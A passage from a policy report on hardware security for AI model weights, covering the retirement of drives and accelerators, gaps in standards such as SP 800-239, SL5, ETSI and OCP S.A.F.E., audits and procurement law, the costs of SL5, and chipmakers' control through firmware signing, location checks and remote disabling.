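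If a leaked model would cost the company $1 billion, selling the drives would make financial sense only if it raised the chance of a leak by less than 2 percentage points. For the accelerators, the threshold is 45 percentage points. Under these assumptions, destroying the drives costs little compared with the risk it removes, while destroying the accelerators is hard to justify unless the operator can't clear them. The operator should therefore decide separately for each kind of part.

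| Option | What the operator gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | The used price | Strangers get any remaining data, and attackers get genuine chips to study |
| Reuse for less sensitive work | More use of the hardware, without a sale | Staff or customers with less clearance may reach old data |
| Return to a lessor | The end of the lease payments | The lessor may own the drives and object to their destruction |
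| Destruction | Strong protection, if the method is thorough | The hardware loses its value and becomes waste, and a contractor may not really destroy it |

Reuse is often a good compromise because the hardware stays under the operator's control. Connolly reports that Revision 2 advises purging drives for internal reuse at every level of sensitivity. The operator should also add the server to its next cluster as a new machine, with new credentials and no access to its old keys.

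An operator that leases hardware has to agree on retirement terms before signing. The lease could let the operator keep or destroy the drives for a fixed price, and specify who resets the BMC and releases ownership of the chips. Without such terms, the operator may have to choose between breaking the contract and handing over a drive it can't erase.

Google's infrastructure overview describes wiping retired drives in a multi-step process with two independent checks, and physically destroying any drive that fails. No large operator seems to have published a comparable process for retired AI accelerators.

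Hiring a contractor to retire hardware can expose the data on it. The investment bank Morgan Stanley hired a moving company with no experience in data destruction to retire thousands of drives and servers. The moving company sold many of them, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still readable. In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the bank $35 million over failures that affected about 15 million customers.

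Smaller failures may be common. In a survey by Blancco, over 30% of enterprises reported a data leak in the previous year, and a third of those leaks came from redeployed drives or devices that still contained data. That would mean about one enterprise in ten had such a leak. Blancco sells erasure products, so it has an interest in the result.

Certificates alone might not expose such a failure. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each drive that lists its serial number, the method and tool used, and the person who checked the result. They also recommend that organisations record when each drive arrives, leaves its last place of use and reaches the place of sanitization. Without those records, an operator with 99,990 valid certificates may not notice that ten of its original 100,000 drives have none.

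### What the next buyer can't see

A buyer of used accelerators can confirm that they are genuine, since the maker's certificates still work, but learning their history is much harder. The first owner's records show which parts technicians replaced, whether anyone opened a debug port and whether a device ever failed attestation. Sellers have reasons to withhold these records, which could reveal the size and layout of their clusters. If the accelerators are sold through a broker, the buyer may not even know who the first owner was.

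The signed parts list from the factory describes the server before its first owner received it, so it can't show whether anyone altered the server later. A certificate of sanitization is evidence that the seller removed its data, but it doesn't establish that the firmware is unaltered. The NIST draft also advises removing labels that show how sensitive a device's data used to be. This protects the seller, but it removes a clue for the buyer that the hardware may once have been a valuable target.

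A seller could instead provide a signed record for each device, containing its identity, final attestation report, firmware versions, repairs and the state of its ownership fuses. The record wouldn't need to mention the rest of the cluster. The buyer could check the seller's signature and confirm that the identity matches the device, but a dishonest seller could still leave things out.

Each resale risks losing the device's record. If each of three sellers passes the record on correctly 90% of the time, the third buyer has only a 73% chance of receiving it complete. A buyer without a complete record can still erase the device, reinstall its firmware and enrol it as used hardware, but has good reason to keep it away from the most valuable model weights.

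## Which standards cover this lifecycle, and who checks compliance?

None of the five main documents on this subject binds a private operator by itself, and none gives a full procedure for repairing or retiring an accelerator. To cover all seven phases, an operator has to combine several documents and write some rules of its own.

SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, and the SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, are drafts. RAND's 2024 guide to protecting model weights is a research report. The European standards body ETSI has published a finished specification for designers of AI platforms, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026). The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (OCP S.A.F.E., 2023) describes a procedure for reviewing firmware.

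| Phase | SP 800-239 draft | SL5 draft | ETSI | RAND | S.A.F.E. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | General advice on roots of trust | Detailed requirements for accelerators | Secure start-up, isolation between tenants | Verified hardware at the top level | Review of architecture and code |
| Manufacture | Threats only | Tamper protection, screening of developers | Debug ports off afterwards | General supply-chain measures | Search for leftover debug features |
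| Delivery | Threats only | Approved sellers, inspection, sample tests | Nothing specific | General supply-chain measures | Hash of the reviewed firmware |
| Enrolment | General advice on authentication | Device identity and attestation | General rules on authentication | General access controls | Hash of the reviewed firmware |
| Operation | Main focus | Signed code, isolation, output limits | Logs, monitoring, recovery of training | Main focus | Review of each firmware release |
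| Repair | Recovery of jobs, not parts | Escorts, but no maintenance controls | A recovery mode, but no rules for technicians | General insider and physical security | Description of diagnostic functions |
| Retirement | Nothing | No controls for disposing of storage | Only a record of the model | No procedure for accelerators | Description of erase functions |

### What the texts leave out

SP 800-239 does not cover the supply chain or personnel. Private organisations may follow the draft voluntarily. Public comments closed on September 25, 2026. NIST intends the analysis as groundwork for later guidelines, so detailed requirements will need at least one more document.

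Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft covers ten of the 20 control families in NIST's SP 800-53. It omits maintenance and media protection, the second of which includes disposing of storage. Operators need existing high-security baselines for the controls the draft doesn't cover, and Thiergart and colleagues plan to map their rules to those baselines in a later version. The draft quotes a NIST passage that lists maintenance and disposal among the phases needing tamper protection, but its own guidance there mentions only design, manufacturing and integration.

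Existing baselines work reasonably well for technicians and disk drives, which they were written to cover, but less well for an accelerator whose fuses hold a previous owner's key or one too broken to confirm that it has erased its memory.

ETSI takes its baseline from a standard for consumer devices such as smart doorbells, which are quite unlike a training cluster. One of ETSI's tables marks that standard's ban on universal default passwords "n/a", but a binding annex lists the ban as mandatory wherever passwords are used. A designer could conclude either that the ban applies or that it doesn't. This matters for baseboard management controllers (BMCs), which often ship with well-known passwords.

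ETSI also requires makers to disable debug ports after manufacture, but doesn't explain whether a port that opens only for a signed request, as in Caliptra, counts as disabled. An optional annex recommends using the BMC to recover from an attack. Given the BMC flaws described earlier, an operator that does this may be relying on a component the intruder controls.

A buyer can close part of the retirement gap by also requiring OCP S.O.L.I.D. compliance. Semiconductor Engineering reports that S.O.L.I.D. requires drives to support sanitization under NIST's SP 800-88. This rule is in the storage category, so it applies to drives but not to accelerators.

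### When the operator checks itself

Under the SL5 draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that its secure rooms meet the standard. Government agencies normally accredit such rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private certification gives meaningful assurance.

Self-certification can create a conflict of interest, because the officer who signs may report to the executive who wants the cluster running. But it is the quickest kind of check, and it does not require giving an outsider access to some of the company's most sensitive rooms. A company could reduce the conflict by having the officer report to its board and letting an outside team repeat a sample of the checks.

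### How a S.A.F.E. review works

Large data-centre companies have long hired outsiders to audit their suppliers' firmware. S.A.F.E. replaces several such audits with one review that many customers can use. It covers products, not the clusters built from them, and goes through five steps:

1. The maker chooses a reviewer from an approved list and agrees on the scope.
2. The reviewer checks the maker's threat model, or writes one if the maker has none.
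3. The reviewer examines the design and source code, and sometimes tests the hardware.
4. The maker fixes the problems, and the reviewer checks the fixes.
5. The reviewer gives the maker a detailed confidential report and, if the maker asks, a short signed report for publication.

Reviews have three levels. Scope 1 covers the code and architecture, including the ROM, secure start-up and any passwords or keys left in the firmware. Scope 2 adds the boundaries between components, such as encrypted connections and protected environments. Scope 3 adds resistance to physical attack. A review can apply different levels to different parts of one chip, for instance Scope 3 to the root of trust and Scope 2 to the main processor cores.

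In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) give examples from their work at NCC Group, which sells these reviews. In one device, they found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected environment, which could have let one exploit the other. In another, they disturbed the main chip electrically or by similar means and soon showed that an attacker could plausibly bypass its firmware checks. Reading documentation alone would probably not have revealed either problem.

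The short report lists the vulnerabilities with severity scores, but a review has no pass mark. This is easy to overlook because the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* describes a listed device as an "approved product".

The maker also controls much of what buyers see. It picks the reviewer, and no report appears unless it asks for one. It can withhold findings while it works on a fix, typically for up to 90 days. If a product has no report, a buyer can't tell whether nobody reviewed it, the fixes are unfinished or the results were embarrassing.

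A technical committee approves each reviewer for a trial year, then for one to three years at a time. To keep reviews independent, a reviewer can't be controlled by a company it audits or affiliated with a firm that sells vulnerabilities. It can lose its approval for serious mistakes, such as endorsing firmware that contains a built-in password. Kondziela and colleagues say that a reviewer can refuse to issue the short report if the maker hasn't supplied enough information.

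The Open Compute Project requires a review of every production version of a device's firmware. If a cluster uses ten kinds of device and each gets an update every two months, the makers need 60 reviews a year. Later reviews are shorter because they focus on what has changed, but they still take time. When a maker releases an urgent fix before it has been reviewed, the operator may have to choose between reviewed firmware with a known flaw and corrected firmware that nobody outside the maker has examined. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, installing the fix is usually better.

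For an operator, the most useful part of the short report is the firmware's hash. The operator can add it to the verifier's policy and accept only reviewed releases, with a written exception for emergencies. But the hash doesn't prove that the maker built the firmware from the source code the reviewer read. To prove that, the reviewer would have to build the firmware from that code independently and get the same hash.

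### Do outside audits reach the hardware?

An audit of an operator covers whatever its contract specifies, which in Apple's case left out physical security at outside data centres.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on September 29, 2026, will bring more audits. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Until those standards appear, there is little reason to assume that the auditors will examine firmware, spare parts or retired drives. NVIDIA's participation could matter most for hardware, because an audit of NVIDIA could cover the keys that sign firmware for much of the industry.

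### Procurement law

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, is the clearest route to a binding rule in the United States. It instructs the secretary of defense to develop a security framework for the department's AI and to weigh costs against benefits, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

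The section places no direct duty on most AI companies. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the department has to write the framework into its procurement rules and into CMMC, its certification programme for contractors. The rules would then apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. A company that trains models only for commercial customers would be unaffected, unless its suppliers adopted the same rules for all their customers.

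CMMC already requires compliance assessments, which the contractor, a certified outside assessor or the government carries out, depending on the level. A false statement about compliance can be expensive. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* reports that throughout 2025, the US Justice Department reached settlements with companies that had accepted security clauses without doing the work to comply.

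Section 1513 could apply to hardware, because it covers physical security as well as cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* notes that section 1512 requires a departmental AI policy that addresses counterfeit parts. Whether contractors will also have to attest accelerators or control repairs depends on the section 1513 framework.

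Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* warns that provisions that depend on new procurement rules sometimes take two to four years or longer to take effect. Counting from December 2025, such a delay would last until at least the end of 2027 and possibly until the end of 2029, by which time the SL5 Task Force wants the strictest protections to be available.

European rules put more of the burden on makers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that sell hardware or software in the EU to handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates during a product's support period. Under the original timetable, most of its duties apply from December 2027. The act doesn't set rules for how operators run clusters. Wired-Gov reported in early 2026 that ETSI was still developing a way to assess compliance with a related standard on AI security, EN 304 223.

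The UK government's programme on secure AI infrastructure is at the research stage. The government is collecting ideas and evidence from companies and researchers through a call for information, and has not yet set requirements for operators to meet or auditors to check.

### Is SL5 too strict?

Thiergart and colleagues argue that companies must start now if they want the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, since nobody can add a shielded building or a new chip feature at short notice. They want companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the task force, predicts in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that without such preparation, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5.

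The FlexHEG study gives a timeline of 3.7 to 7.9 years for chips with built-in protection. If SL5's chip features took as long and work began in March 2026, they would be in general use between late 2029 and early 2034. That supports starting early but also makes the target date look optimistic.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2024 stated the objection about speed most clearly, warning that strong security for model weights could slow innovation and reduce access to AI. The SL5 draft would change how researchers work because it bans interactive coding on systems that can read protected weights. Even a small correction would need testing and a signature before it could run. If 10,000 accelerators sat idle for a day while a job waited for approval, the operator would lose the $720,000 calculated earlier.

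Training across several sites is harder. Guo and Tomlinson report that Microsoft connects data centres with dedicated optical fibre so that they can train a model together almost in real time. The SL5 draft keeps each protected group of machines in one building and requires staff to carry large transfers between groups on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, exchanging gradients once a day. A job with ten-second steps normally combines gradients 8,640 times a day, so a daily exchange would need a very different training method. They concede that distributed training may be infeasible under the draft's rule.

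RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024 and expected that companies would need help from the national security community. Anthropic cited both points when it revised its safety policy in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues also question whether private companies can vet their staff well enough and whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

The US Congress was more cautious about cost than the task force, requiring the Pentagon to tailor its framework to costs and benefits. The SL5 draft doesn't estimate the total cost, so the case for SL5 is hard to compare with other uses of the money. According to Google DeepMind's framework, one company's precautions are worth less if its rivals don't adopt them. The only company to pay for SL5 may fall behind its competitors while a thief takes a similar model from a less careful one.

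These objections are stronger against operating at SL5 today than against preparing for it. Putting security requirements into a chip contract or choosing a site where shielding can be added later costs far less than running every experiment under the full rules. But some preparations, especially custom chips and buildings, are expensive even if the company never activates SL5. It seems sensible to make the cheaper preparations now and to settle the question of distributed training before building sites that depend on the answer.

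### What the maker still controls

Requiring accelerators to run only firmware signed by the maker prevents intruders from running their own, but it also makes the owner dependent on the maker for firmware for as long as the chip is in use.

| What the maker controls | What it could do after the sale | How the operator can limit this |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing keys | Add, remove or restrict functions in an update | Test updates before installing them, and require its own signature too |
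| Reference values | Approve a harmful release, or stop approving an old one | Keep signed copies and set its own policy |
| Device certificates | Revoke a device, so that it fails attestation | Decide in advance how the key service should respond |
| Repairs and updates | End support for a model | Negotiate a support period and keep spares |

Requiring the operator's signature lets it block the maker's firmware updates, but it still depends on the maker because it can't replace that firmware with its own. An operator that refuses every update also goes without security fixes.

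An accelerator whose certificate has been revoked can still calculate, but a verifier that checks with the maker will reject it. If the operator's key service automatically follows the verifier's decision, the accelerator gets no keys and can't work on protected models. Mistakenly revoking a whole product line's certificates could therefore stop a cluster's work on those models.

An operator can guard against this by treating "revoked" as a reason to investigate and withhold *new* keys, while a senior staff member decides whether the current job may continue. The risk is that the job keeps running when the maker revoked the certificates because somebody stole their keys. The delay in importing revocations to an isolated network protects the job from a mistaken revocation but slows the response to a theft.

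A government could order the maker to sign an update or revoke a customer's devices, and a thief with the maker's keys could secretly do the same. S.A.F.E. is meant to reduce this kind of dependence on the maker. The Open Compute Project describes an ideal in which customers don't have to trust a single entity for any security-critical component. An operator with signing rights could come closer to this ideal by signing only releases that an outside reviewer has examined, so that a harmful update would have to get past the maker, the reviewer and the operator.

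### Location checks and remote disabling

Some US lawmakers want to use chipmakers' control over their products to stop chip smuggling. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to build location verification into advanced AI chips within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would also have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. Representative Bill Foster proposed going further by preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. Neither proposal had become law by the end of 2025. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification.

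A location check can work by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the greatest possible distance is:

distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. If the owner could have used a radio link, where signals travel at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit rises to 1,500 kilometres. That may be enough to show that a chip is on the wrong continent, but not always to show which country it is in. Shanghai, for example, is about 700 kilometres from Taipei.

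An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless someone near the server has the chip's private key. The method therefore depends on the same protected key as attestation. It also conflicts with SL5, because an accelerator on a completely isolated network can't answer an outside server. On such a network, an inspector would have to bring a timing device into the building or accept another kind of evidence.

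On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator responded to the US proposals by summoning NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 accelerator contained a backdoor. The regulator pointed to US lawmakers' calls for tracking and to reports that tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20.

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, replied that the company's GPUs do not and should not have backdoors or kill switches. He argued that hackers and hostile states would exploit any such control. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found security flaws. He also rejected the comparison with features for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those.

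Reber's objection is strongest against remote disabling. If one set of keys could stop every accelerator of a certain model, a thief, a government or a mistake could halt many clusters at once. A timing check only produces information, so it carries much less risk, although it reveals where a company keeps its hardware. In December 2025, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in.

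Supporters of mandatory checks can reply that smugglers won't install optional software. A legal requirement would catch more of them but also give foreign buyers a reason to distrust American chips and buy elsewhere.

Outsiders can't easily confirm NVIDIA's denial because much of the company's firmware is closed. The denial also describes only the chips as they are now, and a signed update could add a restriction later if the owner installed it. Published reviews of each firmware release would give buyers in any country better evidence than the maker's promise.
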